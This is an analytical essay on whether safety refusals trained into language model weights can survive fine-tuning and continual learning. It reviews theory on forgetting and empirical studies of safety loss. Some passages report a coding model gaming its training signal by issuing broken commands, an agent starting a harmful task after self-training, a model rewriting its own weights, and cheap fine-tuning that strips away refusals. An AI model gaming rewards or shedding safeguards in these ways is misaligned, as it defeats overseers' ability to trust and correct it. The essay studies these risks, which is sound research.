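# Whether safety constraints can be held fixed in weights that keep changing

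## What holding a constraint fixed in changing weights would require

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its weights. Developers start with random weights and run a training procedure that adjusts them until the network's outputs score well on some measure. In a large language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT or Claude, the same weights hold grammar, facts, programming skill and the tendency to refuse certain requests. Later training, to add a skill or repair a fault, changes those weights again. The question is whether developers can guarantee that a safety requirement trained into the weights will survive these changes, or can only check afterwards whether it has.

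The wish for a requirement that nothing can amend predates chatbots. In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, under which a powerful AI would act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. The process that carries out the specification of values could therefore also revise it. Some people who like the general idea still want a small core that cannot be revised.

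### Weights, updates and trained refusals

Each connection between two units in a network has a weight, which controls how strongly activity in one unit affects the other. Training measures the network's error on a batch of examples with a single number, the loss, and then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ is the full list of weights, L is the loss on the current batch, ∇L (the gradient) is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η is a small step size. The rule uses only the current loss, so if the batch contains no harmful requests, no term in the step preserves whatever arrangement of weights produces refusals.

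Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a large body of text. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, more specific dataset, such as example conversations in which dangerous requests are politely refused. Usually they add reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer people prefer, and the language model is trained to increase a reward based on those predictions. The resulting tendency to refuse is statistical and spread over many weights, so an engineer cannot lock it like a line of code. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, points out that no firewall separates "safety weights" from "capability weights", at least in models trained by standard methods.

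### How developers update models in late 2026

Developers of large chatbots still usually train a model, freeze its weights, evaluate it and then deploy it, so the weights do not change while people use it. When a chatbot recalls a user's name, software has fetched a stored note and added it to the model's input.

New versions come quickly, however. *Last Week in AI #345* (2026) reported that OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol on 22 September 2026 and GPT-6.1 Sol a week later, and that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 in the same weeks. Preserving refusals is a problem only when new training starts from weights that already carry them, because a developer who trains a successor from scratch trains the refusals in again.

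Fine-tuning services start from such weights by design. A customer supplies data and gets back a specialised version of the company's model. OpenAI is leaving this business. It has closed its platform to new users, according to a May 2026 update to its *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024), and plans to restrict the creation of new self-serve training jobs on 6 January 2027. Models that customers have already tuned will run until OpenAI retires their base models. Google's Vertex AI platform lets customers adapt Gemini models, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, an early 2026 article in the AI publication Transformer. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further without asking permission.

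Learning during use has begun in at least one commercial product. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, retrains its coding model Composer on users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from users' sessions with the current version, converts the users' responses into rewards, and adjusts all the weights. It then runs test suites to check for significant regressions and deploys the new version if the results are good. One round takes about five hours. In a live comparison, the method raised the share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code by 2.28% and cut dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. For an earlier model, which suggests code as the user types, Cursor needed only 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a version and gather the data for the next training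 step. Each version's weights stay fixed while it is in use, so this is still the usual cycle of training followed by deployment, but the time for evaluation has shrunk from weeks to a few hours at most.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in August 2025 that continual learning (learning from a stream of experience without starting again) might be less difficult than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026 (both quoted in Transformer). In February 2026, however, Amodei said that deployed agents have fixed weights, that this makes alignment easier, and that he doubted continual learning was needed at all. He also raised the possibility of forgoing it for the sake of safety. Much of the work on continual learning leaves the weights unchanged. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) observe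 that the field largely treats the problem as one of managing context, which means choosing what text to give an unchanged model.

### Three meanings of "fixed"

A constraint could be fixed in the sense that the weights that implement it do not change, that the model's behaviour does not change on a list of tested inputs, or that its behaviour does not change on any possible input. People who argue about whether safety can be locked in often have different senses in mind.

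Fixed numbers are the easiest to verify, by comparing digital fingerprints of the weight file taken before and after an update. But the fingerprint has to cover every number that affects the output. Low-rank adaptation, a popular and inexpensive form of fine-tuning, trains small additional layers on top of a frozen base model. The original file stays identical to the last bit, yet the combined model can behave quite differently. Behavior can also change over a conversation while all the weights stay frozen. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, sort adaptive systems by where the adaptation occurs: in the current session's text, in an external store that persists between sessions, or in the system's parameters, a level they describe as still under research. Safeguards already weaken at the first level, within one long session and with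 no change to the weights. Frozen weights do preserve the mapping from a complete input, including earlier conversation, to the probabilities of the possible outputs, along with any flaws in that mapping.

Developers can only measure whether behaviour stays fixed on the inputs they test. Suppose a developer draws 1,000 harmful requests at random from some population and an updated model refuses every one. The developer can then be 95% confident that the model complies with fewer than about 0.3% of requests in that population. The test provides no confidence about a different population, in particular the requests of someone searching for one that works.

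Most people who speak of a guarantee mean one that covers a model's behaviour on all inputs. Only a proof could provide this, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 prompts of just 100 tokens, far too many to test. Holding all of the model's behaviour constant on every input would defeat the purpose, because the model could then learn nothing. A more sensible aim is to let outputs change as long as none violates the constraint, which requires a way to measure violations.

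### A violation score and a guarantee

Write v(θ, x) for the probability that a model with weights θ does the forbidden thing on input x, for instance gives working instructions in reply to a request for a weapon. A violation score φ(θ) sums up v over the inputs that matter, and the constraint is

φ(θ) ≤ δ

for some small limit δ. A good deal depends on how φ does the summing. If it is the average over a population of harmful requests, then φ is one minus the refusal rate (the share of harmful test requests that the model declines), and δ = 0.01 permits a model that reliably answers one request in every hundred. An attacker needs only that one. If φ is instead the maximum of v over all inputs, δ = 0.01 means that no request whatever has more than a 1% chance of success, which is far stronger and far harder to establish.

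Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, turn the averaged version into a requirement on updating. They treat an update mechanism M as a function that takes the current weights and a new dataset D′ and returns a change to the weights. The mechanism is δ-safe if

for every D′: E[φ(θ + M(θ, D′), x, y)] ≤ δ

where the φ inside the brackets scores a single example, with input x and correct answer y, and E is the average over the data on which the constraint was originally defined. Two consequences follow. The model has to satisfy the constraint before the first update, since the new dataset might be empty. And a mechanism that ignores the data and never changes anything is perfectly δ-safe. Safety in this sense is therefore cheap on its own; the difficulty lies in having it together with useful learning, because a network's ability to keep what it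 has learned competes with its ability to learn something new.

A weight-level guarantee is a proof that every set of weights an update process can reach satisfies the constraint. If R is the set of reachable weights, the proof must show φ(θ) ≤ δ for every θ in R. R includes all weights the process can reach in any number of rounds, so small increases in violation can add up. An update procedure that provably adds no more than 0.001 to the violation score each round can start from zero and still break a limit of 0.01 on the eleventh round, which is a little over two days at Composer's pace.

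### Four sources of change

How large R is depends on who or what is doing the changing.

A constraint can drift without anyone deciding to change it. In a hypothetical from the Oxford piece, a coding assistant learns from its users' satisfaction. Users sometimes object to a refusal by explaining, often truthfully, that they are security professionals, and over thousands of conversations the assistant becomes less likely to refuse. A guarantee against unintended drift alone would need to cover only the data that ordinary use produces.

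A careless updater decides to change a model for some other purpose, without considering the effect on its safeguards. For example, a firm might fine-tune a model on its customer-service records and never test whether it still refuses harmful requests. Earlier research cited by Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that fine-tuning can weaken safeguards even when the user means no harm. Since nobody can list in advance what data careless people will train a model on, a guarantee against careless updates has to cover any dataset, as the definition of δ-safety does.

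Whether a constraint survives an updater who wants to remove it depends on what that person controls. Someone who can only supply data may, in an example from Pacchiardi and colleagues, send a model a series of harmless-looking chemistry questions that gradually shift its refusals. A δ-safe mechanism would still preserve the constraint, because "every D′" includes the worst one. But the definition takes M as given, and someone who has the weights on their own computer can replace M with any other procedure. R is then the whole space of possible weights, some of which certainly violate the constraint, so no proof about M applies.

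Finally, the model itself can shape its training signal without editing its weights. Cursor at first discarded training examples in which Composer had issued an invalid command to one of its tools, and Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures from counting against it. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by counting such commands as failures. A model can now also edit its weights directly. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (November 2026), Fan, He and colleagues gave an open model with 27 billion parameters access to its own weights, its graded answers to mathematics problems and a limited number of test runs, but blocked gradients and optimisers. The model diagnosed where its answers went wrong and wrote new values into its weights, and its best edit raised its accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on 490 problems it had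 never seen. In five of the first eight sessions that included a check on reserved problems, it withdrew its edit. A model from the same family with 9 billion parameters submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

The experiment gave a cooperative model a set task, so it is evidence of ability, not of any wish to remove a constraint. Edits were checked for mathematical accuracy before they were applied, and a model could improve on that measure while its refusals got worse. People also still set the boundary of R, and the software blocked edits to the input embedding, the last normalisation step and the output layer. A model with unrestricted write access would be in the same position as the person who has the weights at home.

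### Bounded and legible updates

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, the third post in a 2026 sequence on the forum LessWrong, adds two distinctions that apply to all four sources. It calls updates unbounded if they can move a system arbitrarily far from the version that evaluators examined before release. It also separates legible updates, typically text that a person can read, from inscrutable ones, typically weight changes. Both distinctions are matters of degree, and the post rates the risks as much more severe when updates are both unbounded and inscrutable.

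A coding agent's short file of notes about a project is fairly bounded, and an overseer can read it and delete anything harmful. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative stresses that nobody knows a reliable way to do the same for a harmful pattern in the weights. A low-rank adapter falls in between, because an overseer can't interpret its numbers but can restore the base model exactly by removing it. Composer's successive versions are opaque, and Jackson and colleagues describe a check for regressions in each round but no limit on the total change over many rounds. Text has its own weakness, because an agent can copy a file of instructions to other agents much more easily than it can copy weights.

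According to the LessWrong post, companies are somewhat unlikely to release agents with unbounded, opaque updates to the general public, though open-source ones will probably appear eventually, and competition from those could change the companies' minds. If companies do avoid such updates, bounds will matter a good deal, but it is easy to expect too much of them. Fan and colleagues made a damaged copy of their model by overwriting eight rows of a single matrix with strong random noise, and the copy's accuracy fell to zero. A cap on how many weights an update may change would have allowed this. A cap on the size of the change is more promising, but it guarantees safety only if someone can prove that every set of weights inside the cap satisfies φ(θ) ≤ δ.

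## The argument from the stability–plasticity tradeoff

One reason to doubt that anyone can supply such a proof is the tradeoff between stability, a neural network's ability to keep what it has learned, and plasticity, its ability to learn new things. When a network learns something new, the changes to its weights can destroy what it learned before, but a network that resists such changes has trouble learning anything. Researchers knew about this tradeoff decades before anyone trained chatbots to refuse requests.

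### The dilemma of the 1980s

In *Some Psychophysiological and Pharmacological Correlates of a Developmental, Cognitive, and Motivational Theory*, Grossberg (1984) described the stability–plasticity dilemma as a design problem that every brain has to solve: "How are stability without rigidity and adaptability without chaos achieved?" For example, an adult's sense of where to reach for a visible object seems stable, yet it can adapt rapidly when the person puts on prisms that invert the view. If memory can change that quickly when necessary, Grossberg asked, what stops it from changing just as quickly in response to every meaningless fluctuation?

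*Adaptive Resonance Theory* (Carpenter and Grossberg, 1986) proposed a solution to the stability–plasticity dilemma. It described a network that sorts patterns into categories by comparing each new pattern with a stored prototype. If the match is close enough, the network refines that prototype. Otherwise a second subsystem switches the category off, and the search continues until the network finds a better match or opens a new category. Carpenter and Grossberg explained that without this second subsystem, the network would either be too rigid to form new categories or would endlessly recode the old ones. With it, the categories stabilize regardless of the order, number or complexity of the binary patterns the network receives. So the dilemma began as an engineering problem, and the proposed answer was to store unfamiliar patterns separately.

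Most neural networks since then have used a different design, in which every example adjusts one shared set of weights. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes a 1989 experiment in which McCloskey and Cohen showed how badly such a network can forget. They trained a network on the 17 single-digit sums that involve adding one until it got all of them right, then trained it on the 17 that involve adding two. Its score on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of the new training, to 1% after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth. People who learn one list of word pairs and then a conflicting list forget the first one much more gradually.

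McCloskey and Cohen blamed the forgetting on the shared weights, which also allow a network to generalise from its examples. Researchers soon found ways to reduce it, mostly by making the network use different units for different patterns. French's method strengthened the most active units for each pattern and weakened the rest. It worked as long as there weren't too many patterns, but networks with such sparse codes generalised less well and were worse at telling examples apart. Hetherington and Seidenberg found that a network which seemed to have forgotten everything could often relearn it very quickly, so some of the old learning must have survived. Fast relearning helps little with a safety constraint, because the model violates the constraint until it has relearned it.

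McRae and Hetherington showed, however, that in domains with a lot of regular structure, a network first trained on a random sample of the domain no longer suffered catastrophic interference. Language has a lot of regular structure, and large language models get extensive preliminary training, so they might not forget the way the addition network did. Grossberg still argues, in *A Path Toward Explainable AI and Autonomous Adaptive Intelligence*, that deep learning does not solve the dilemma. In *The Embodied Brain of SOVEREIGN2*, he describes the dilemma as a problem of balancing fast learning with stable memory, which is a much weaker claim than saying the two cannot be combined.

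### From forgetting to safety

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative applies this history to safety, arguing that a model that can forget its old capabilities could also forget its safety training, because no barrier separates the two. It claims only that a model that learns aggressively from its users "might" gradually overwrite the patterns that made it safe. It also suggests limiting how far a model may drift and designing models to separate stable components from plastic ones, both of which would be pointless if the problem could not be solved.

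Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) go much further in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*. They argue that training on an unrelated task often damages a model's safe behaviour, even when that behaviour depends on a tiny share of the possible directions in weight space. If it depended mainly on 1,000 directions in a space of 10 billion weights, a step in a random direction would have only about one ten-millionth of its squared length along them, and so should do little harm. But training steps aren't random, and the direction in which the new task pushes the weights changes as they move. The paper proves that loss of alignment is "structurally inevitable" if safety depends on a few sharply sensitive directions, training on the new task starts almost at right angles to them, and the curvature of the new task's loss then bends the path toward them. Early in training, movement along the sensitive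 directions grows at least as fast as the square of training time, and the damage at least as fast as its fourth power, so doubling the training time multiplies this minimum damage by sixteen.

This is a serious result about ordinary fine-tuning, but "inevitable" holds only under the theorem's conditions. The theorem assumes that the path bends toward the sensitive directions, which is a large part of the conclusion. It also describes gradient descent with nothing to steer it back, and its measure of damage includes any change in the model's answers on safety data, even one that leaves the model well within its limit. Springer and colleagues call the fragility an intrinsic property of gradient descent, but they also hope for new methods that take curvature into account.

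In *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, named after a social network for AI agents, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that no society of agents can at once keep improving itself, remain isolated from outside correction and keep its safety unchanged. In their model, the agents generate a finite set of outputs each round and train only on those, so behaviour that happens to be missing from the set gets no training signal to maintain it. They also prove that, without outside input, the information the agents' weights carry about human standards can never increase. It could still stay the same, so the decline has to come from the finite samples. The claim does not cover agents whose developer tests each new version against a safety standard and rejects the ones that fail, because those agents are no longer isolated.

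None of these works draws an unconditional conclusion about safety constraints in weights. The general argument that people take from them is therefore a reconstruction:

1. A network stores a safety constraint and its skills in the same weights.
2. When developers train the constraint in, they do not know what the network will have to learn later.
3. Learning those later tasks will move the shared weights.
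4. Therefore, no constraint trained into the weights is guaranteed to survive.

Safety behaviour and capabilities may share weights only partly. Springer and colleagues cite an earlier finding that removing a particular 3% of a model's weights destroyed its safety behaviour, while removing a similar proportion elsewhere left its capabilities intact. Future tasks are also partly predictable, since a company that fine-tunes a model on customer-service records knows roughly what those tasks will be. The main weakness, however, is the inference from moving weights to a broken constraint. Weights can move a long way without breaking a constraint if they move in the right direction, and the argument contains no premise about direction.

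### A model with two weights

A model with two weights, w = (w₁, w₂), is enough to show this. Its output on an input x = (x₁, x₂) is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The weights start at (−1, 0), so the output on c = (1, 0) starts at −1. The constraint is that this output must stay at or below 0.

Now the model has to learn to output 2 on a new input, a = (1, 1), where its current output is also −1. The shortest step that achieves this adds 1.5 to each weight, giving (0.5, 1.5), and gradient descent on the new example would end up there. The output on a is now 2, but the output on c has risen to 0.5, which breaks the constraint even though nobody attacked the model and the new task had nothing to do with c.

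The model could have learned the same task safely. Its output on c depends only on w₁, so a step at right angles to c changes only w₂. Moving w₂ to 3 gives weights of (−1, 3), which output 2 on a and still output −1 on c. Researchers have long made vectors perpendicular to limit forgetting. *Overcoming Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks Using Gram-Schmidt Orthogonalization*, for example, does this with the textbook Gram-Schmidt procedure.

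The safe step is longer than the shortest step (3 against about 2.1) and disturbs other behaviour more. It raises the output on the unprotected input (0, 1) from 0 to 3, whereas the shortest step raises it to 1.5. Much of this extra length and disturbance is unnecessary, because the constraint allows the output on c to rise as far as 0. Moving to (0, 2) satisfies both requirements with a step only 5% longer than the shortest one. In a linear model with n weights, each additional independent input whose output must not change removes one of the n directions in which the model can learn. Fixing this model's exact outputs on both (1, 0) and (0, 1) would therefore fix both weights and prevent it from learning anything.

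There are also tasks that no method can learn without violating the constraint. If the new task is to output 1 on c itself, w₁ has to equal 1, but the constraint requires it to be 0 or less.

Safe directions are harder to follow in neural networks because the networks are not linear. Suppose the output on c were w₁ + w₂² instead of w₁. At (−1, 0), a tiny change in w₂ has almost no effect on the output, so that direction looks safe, but moving w₂ to 3 raises the output from −1 to 8. An updater would have to keep recomputing the safe direction as the weights changed, and in a large network it can only estimate that direction. The paths that Springer and colleagues describe involve a related difficulty, in which the direction that the new task pushes the weights changes as the weights move.

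### Remembering every past task

Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020), in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-HARD*, proved two theorems that seem to support the argument. They consider an algorithm that meets tasks one at a time and carries forward its weights, along with any other information it chooses to store. For each task t, SAT_t is the set of all weights that pass some test of acceptable performance on that task. The algorithm is "optimal" if its weights after every task pass the tests for all the tasks so far:

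θ_t ∈ SAT_1 ∩ SAT_2 ∩ … ∩ SAT_t

It must do this for any sequence of tasks from a permitted collection. Optimality here requires only passing a test on each task, and the test can be as lenient as one likes.

To remain optimal, the algorithm must find weights that are in both the set still acceptable for the earlier tasks and the set acceptable for the new one. This is at least as hard as deciding whether two such sets overlap. If the permitted tasks can produce sufficiently complicated sets, that decision is NP-complete, and optimal continual learning is therefore NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can then solve every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

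The theorem about memory depends on the algorithm having no information about future tasks. Two settings of the weights are equivalent if they satisfy the same permitted tasks. The next task might rule out all but one of the remaining groups of equivalent settings, so the algorithm must keep track of exactly which groups satisfy every task so far. Knoblauch and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, it must be able to reconstruct at least one setting from each of these groups. They call this perfect memory, and use it to explain why methods that store and replay old examples have tended to work better than methods that only discourage changes to the weights.

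Knoblauch and colleagues' illustration of the hardness is less convincing than their theorem. They use a linear model in which each data point confines the weights to a strip between two parallel boundaries, and they say that finding weights inside all the strips is NP-hard. But if the algorithm has kept a list of the boundaries, this is a linear programming problem, which computers can solve in polynomial time. Hardness is easier to believe for real neural networks, which produce far more irregular sets, but it is still hardness in the worst case. Finding the weights that best fit a dataset is NP-hard even for some very small networks, and developers still train enormous ones. Knoblauch and colleagues themselves point out that many NP-hard problems have fast approximate algorithms with performance guarantees, and that nobody had yet tried to derive one for continual learning.

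A developer who wants to preserve one known constraint has a different and easier problem. The updater only has to keep the weights inside SAT_0, the set of weights that satisfy φ(θ) ≤ δ. This set does not shrink as tasks accumulate, and the updater can forget earlier tasks completely. It therefore does not need perfect memory. It needs only a definition of the constraint, made up of a scoring rule and any examples the rule uses, which stays the same size however many tasks follow.

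The hardness result partly applies here, because it concerns the overlap of just two sets, and the weights that satisfy the constraint and those that solve a new task form two sets. But an updater that fails to find a point in the overlap can decline the task and keep its old weights. Knoblauch and colleagues' definition of optimality doesn't allow this, since it requires the model to pass every task. If the updater can decline tasks, computational difficulty prevents the model from learning some of them but doesn't make it violate the constraint.

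The updater still has to determine whether a candidate set of weights lies in SAT_0. If φ is an average over a fixed list of requests, it can run the model on the list, but if φ is a maximum over all possible inputs, checking even one candidate can be intractable. That is an obstacle to a guarantee, but it would be equally so for a model that never learned anything new.

### Limited room

Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, trace the tradeoff to a shortage of room. They consider an agent that makes a prediction at each step from a summary, U_t, of everything it has seen, and revises the summary after each observation, O_t. Its prediction error is the gap between its predictions and those of an agent that remembers the entire history. Under some simplifying assumptions, including that the statistics of the process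 do not change over time, this error approaches

I(future; U_{t−1} | U_t, O_t) + I(future; O_t | U_t)

Here I(A; B | C) is the information that B provides about A beyond what C already provides. The term on the left measures forgetting, the useful information that was in the old summary and is now in neither the new summary nor the latest observation. The term on the right measures implasticity, the useful information in the latest observation that the agent failed to take in.

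In their simplest example, an agent tracks a drifting quantity by moving its estimate a fraction α of the way toward each noisy observation, and it can store the estimate only to limited precision. As α increases, forgetting rises and implasticity falls, although both trends reverse slightly when α is close to 1. With unlimited precision, the agent would forget nothing at any value of α below 1, because it could work out its previous estimate from the new one and the latest observation. An agent that could store its whole history would have neither forgetting nor implasticity errors.

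Kumar and colleagues assume an ideal agent that makes perfect use of whatever it has stored, and they set aside the difficulties of gradient descent. Those difficulties probably explain why the addition network forgot the first set of sums. Networks of that kind can usually learn two sets if the examples are mixed together, so a lack of capacity is unlikely to be the cause. A proof about capacity is therefore a poor guide to how much a real model will forget.

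A single fixed constraint should take up a fixed amount of a model's capacity, and Kumar and colleagues note that large networks typically use only a fraction of their physical capacity to hold information from their training data. Limited capacity therefore looks like a weak reason to expect a constraint to disappear from a large language model.

The agent's objective is more worrying. Kumar and colleagues judge the agent by its average reward over an unlimited future, and by this standard forgetting information that will not be needed again is "not catastrophic". This is sensible for their running example, a system that predicts electricity prices. But suppose one request in a million asks for help with a weapon. If every request counts equally, handling these correctly adds only a millionth as much to the average as handling all requests correctly. An agent short of capacity would drop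 its refusals before almost anything else, unless its designers penalised violations very heavily or imposed the constraint separately.

### How much follows

A developer who places no restriction on updates can't guarantee that the constraint will hold, because some of the weights that updates can reach violate it. The same is true of a process that will learn any task it receives, because someone can give it a task that contradicts the constraint, such as outputting 1 on c. The argument is correct to this extent, and this part of it doesn't depend on shared weights.

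Any guarantee also reduces plasticity, though the amount varies enormously. At a minimum, the model must be unable to learn tasks that require violating the constraint, a loss most people would gladly accept. The model may also learn permitted tasks more slowly, or less well, because the updater avoids changes that it cannot show to be safe. The poorer generalisation of French's sparse networks was a loss of this second kind. In the two-weight model, the effect ranged from a step 5% longer than the shortest one to no learning at all, depending on how much the updater protected.

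Nobody has proved that a model can't have both a guarantee and a useful ability to learn, and as a general claim about shared weights it is false. In the two-weight model, an updater that moves the weights only at right angles to c, and skips any task that can't be learned that way, will preserve the constraint forever. It can still train the model to give any output on any single input that isn't a multiple of c. A proof for large language models would have to cover every possible update procedure and rely on something that distinguishes these models from the toy model, such as their curvature or the difficulty of checking all inputs. Springer and colleagues' theorem covers only gradient descent under particular conditions, and Knoblauch and colleagues' theorems cover only algorithms that must retain every past task.

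Experiments give some reason to doubt that preserving safety constraints always greatly reduces a model's ability to learn. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) describes tests on models from three families that improved themselves through further training. The paper reports that a small set of internal features, between 1.2% and 1.8% of the total, was responsible for refusals. Without protection, the models became less safe as they improved. When the researchers penalised changes in the activity of those features, safety scores stayed above 95% and capability gains matched those of unprotected training. This is encouraging but falls well short of a guarantee, because the soft penalty discourages violations without excluding them, and the scores cover only the inputs tested.

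There is also no proof, at least for the general case, that safety constraints can hold while the weights keep changing. The survey *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) lists as an open problem which safety properties can hold across a varied sequence of updates, and under what assumptions. One way to settle the question for a particular model would be to find a certified region, a set of weight values that all provably satisfy the constraint, and show that it is large enough for useful learning.

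### The price of never updating

A model that satisfies the constraint and never changes is trivially safe, so the argument does not apply to it. The disagreement is therefore about how much learning a developer has to give up to guarantee that the constraint continues to hold.

Stopping a model from learning harms safety as well as commercial value. In *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) argue that a safe system must remain correctable, and that a system that modifies itself can keep performing well while losing its ability to absorb corrections. They propose reserving some of a model's capacity to adapt, so that ordinary training can't use it up and people can still correct the model later. They are concerned with systems that modify themselves, but the same concern applies to any constraint that someone wants to make permanent.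 Suppose developers discover that a model's training to refuse dangerous chemistry requests missed a class of compounds. If they have ruled out all further changes to the weights, they can't train the model to refuse requests about those compounds.

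## How much safety training is lost in ordinary updates

Experiments on harmless updates have given very different results. In one, a model trained to refuse harmful requests answered two thirds of them after further training on school maths problems. In another, 50,000 new training examples left a model's refusals almost intact. How much safety training is lost depends on the data and the training settings, and probably on how thoroughly the model had learned to refuse.

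### The first measurements

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two chat models, Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. They then gave the models 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories drawn from the two companies' usage policies, and had GPT-4 score each answer for harmfulness. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten explicitly harmful examples cost less than $0.20 through OpenAI's service and made the model comply with nearly any harmful instruction. Ten examples with no toxic content, written to make the model put obedience first, had much the same effect on both models.

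Besides these attacks, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the models on ordinary public instruction datasets, such as Alpaca and Dolly. Both models became less safe, though less so than after the attacks. Qi and colleagues suggested that the models might have forgotten their safety training, as in catastrophic forgetting, or that the new data might have conflicted with it, because there is a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness. A model trained on data in which the assistant complies with every request may learn to comply with harmful ones too.

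### Single updates and sequences

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, took Llama-2-7B without chat training and taught it to refuse, using 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests that looked harmful. They then fine-tuned it on one of three new tasks and measured its attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that it answered harmfully according to a judge model. The rate was 66.0% after training on 5,000 maths problems, 46.4% after 10,000 programming examples and 6.2% after labelling 5,000 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. With the best protective methods, it stayed below 1% on all three tasks.

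The maths and film-review runs each took 3,000 training steps, so the number of steps can't explain the tenfold difference between them. The 66% figure may overstate the danger to commercial chat models, which get much more safety training than 10,000 examples.

In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat successively on medical questions, legal tasks and programming, with 5,000 examples and about 938 steps at each stage. Their safety score is the average of three measures: the share of 200 harmful requests that the model refuses, its truthfulness, and its freedom from social bias. Without measures to preserve safety, the score fell from 91.4 to 78.3 after the medical stage, 61.5 after the legal stage and 43.6 after programming. Two further stages, on finance and science, lowered it to 32.7 and then 24.9. Mistral-7B-Instruct fell from 88.7 to 39.2 over the first three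 stages.

These scores average refusals, truthfulness and freedom from bias, so they are not refusal rates. Even if refusals fell from 100% to zero, the other two measures must have lost at least 43 points between them for the average to drop from 91.4 to 43.6. Refusals can therefore account for at most about 70% of the decline.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, reported harmful answers separately and used newer models. They trained each model on general instructions (Dolly), school maths, medical questions and reading comprehension, with one pass through the data for each. After each stage they tested it on AdvBench, a public list of 520 harmful requests. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct began with an attack success rate of 2.1% and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 3.2%. Their rates averaged 36.7% and 44.2% over the stages of unprotected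 training. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, averaged 16.6%.

The two studies differ on whether the order of the updates matters. Guo and colleagues tried all six orders of their first three domains, and the final score was always between 40.5 and 44.9. When Bach and colleagues trained Llama-3.1 on random samples of their data, the average attack success rate was 31.9% in the original order but 7.8% when the medical questions came before the maths. A developer therefore can't assume that the damage from a given set of updates will be predictable.

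### Training on self-generated tasks

Some models now produce their own training tasks. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested four Qwen2.5 models before and after Absolute-Zero, a procedure in which a model invents programming tasks, tries to solve them, and earns rewards for correct solutions and for tasks of a useful difficulty. On the 400 harmful requests in the HarmBench test, the models' share of safe responses ranged from 64.0% to 70.5% before the procedure and from 57.0% to 63.5% after it. The smallest drop, 4.5 points, could be chance, but safety fell in all 14 comparisons across four tests. Shao and colleagues also ran the training themselves for 200 steps, testing every ten, and found that safety declined gradually.

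The loss was greatest on requests for malicious code. A 7-billion-parameter model specialised in programming refused 50 of 160 such requests before the training and one afterwards. Since the training consisted of writing and solving programming tasks, it makes sense that refusals to write code fell most. Two of the other models were base models, which had gone through pretraining but no separate safety training. Their share of safe responses also fell, from 64.0% to 59.5% and from 64.8% to 57.0%, but this can't be a loss of deliberately trained refusals.

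Shao and colleagues also tested SEAgent, a system that operates a computer and builds new training tasks from its own recent failures. After this training, the share of tests in which it completed an unsafe action rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. For example, when a user asked it to insert a horrific picture into a normal video to startle people on social media, the trained version opened an image editor and began the task. The untrained version had refused requests of this kind.

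### The elasticity account

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) argues that these losses have a preferred direction. Pretraining uses vastly more data than safety training, so the behaviour it produces is more stable, and further training tends to bring the model back to it. The paper calls this elasticity. Bach and colleagues summarise the idea as a force that each dataset exerts on the model:

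F ∝ |D| · ΔD_KL

Here |D| is the size of the dataset, and ΔD_KL is the change in how far the model's output probabilities are from the dataset's. Because the pretraining data is so much larger, a small move away from it produces a strong pull back.

The account predicts that pretrained models resist safety training and that safety-trained models rebound quickly. To test the first prediction, the researchers took an earlier and a later version of a model, both saved during its training, and trained each on data matched to the other. Training the later version back toward the earlier one gave a lower training loss than the reverse for every model and dataset they tried. On rebound, Bach and colleagues report from the same work that models with more safety training deteriorated faster when the new data conflicted with it, and that larger models declined faster at first.

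This is good evidence that safety training is easier to undo than to put in. It is weaker evidence about harmless updates, because the rebound tests used data that opposed the earlier training, unlike the maths problems a developer might use for fine-tuning. The formula also gives only a proportion, so developers can't use it to predict how much safety a particular update will remove. Elasticity doesn't explain the decline in the base models that Shao and colleagues tested, because those models were already at their pretrained behaviour when the new training began.

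### Which examples do the damage

Bach and colleagues found a link between harmless data and this return to pretrained behaviour. For each example in Dolly, they computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights and measured its length, which shows how strongly that one example pushes on the weights:

G_i = ‖∇L(x_i, y_i; θ₀)‖

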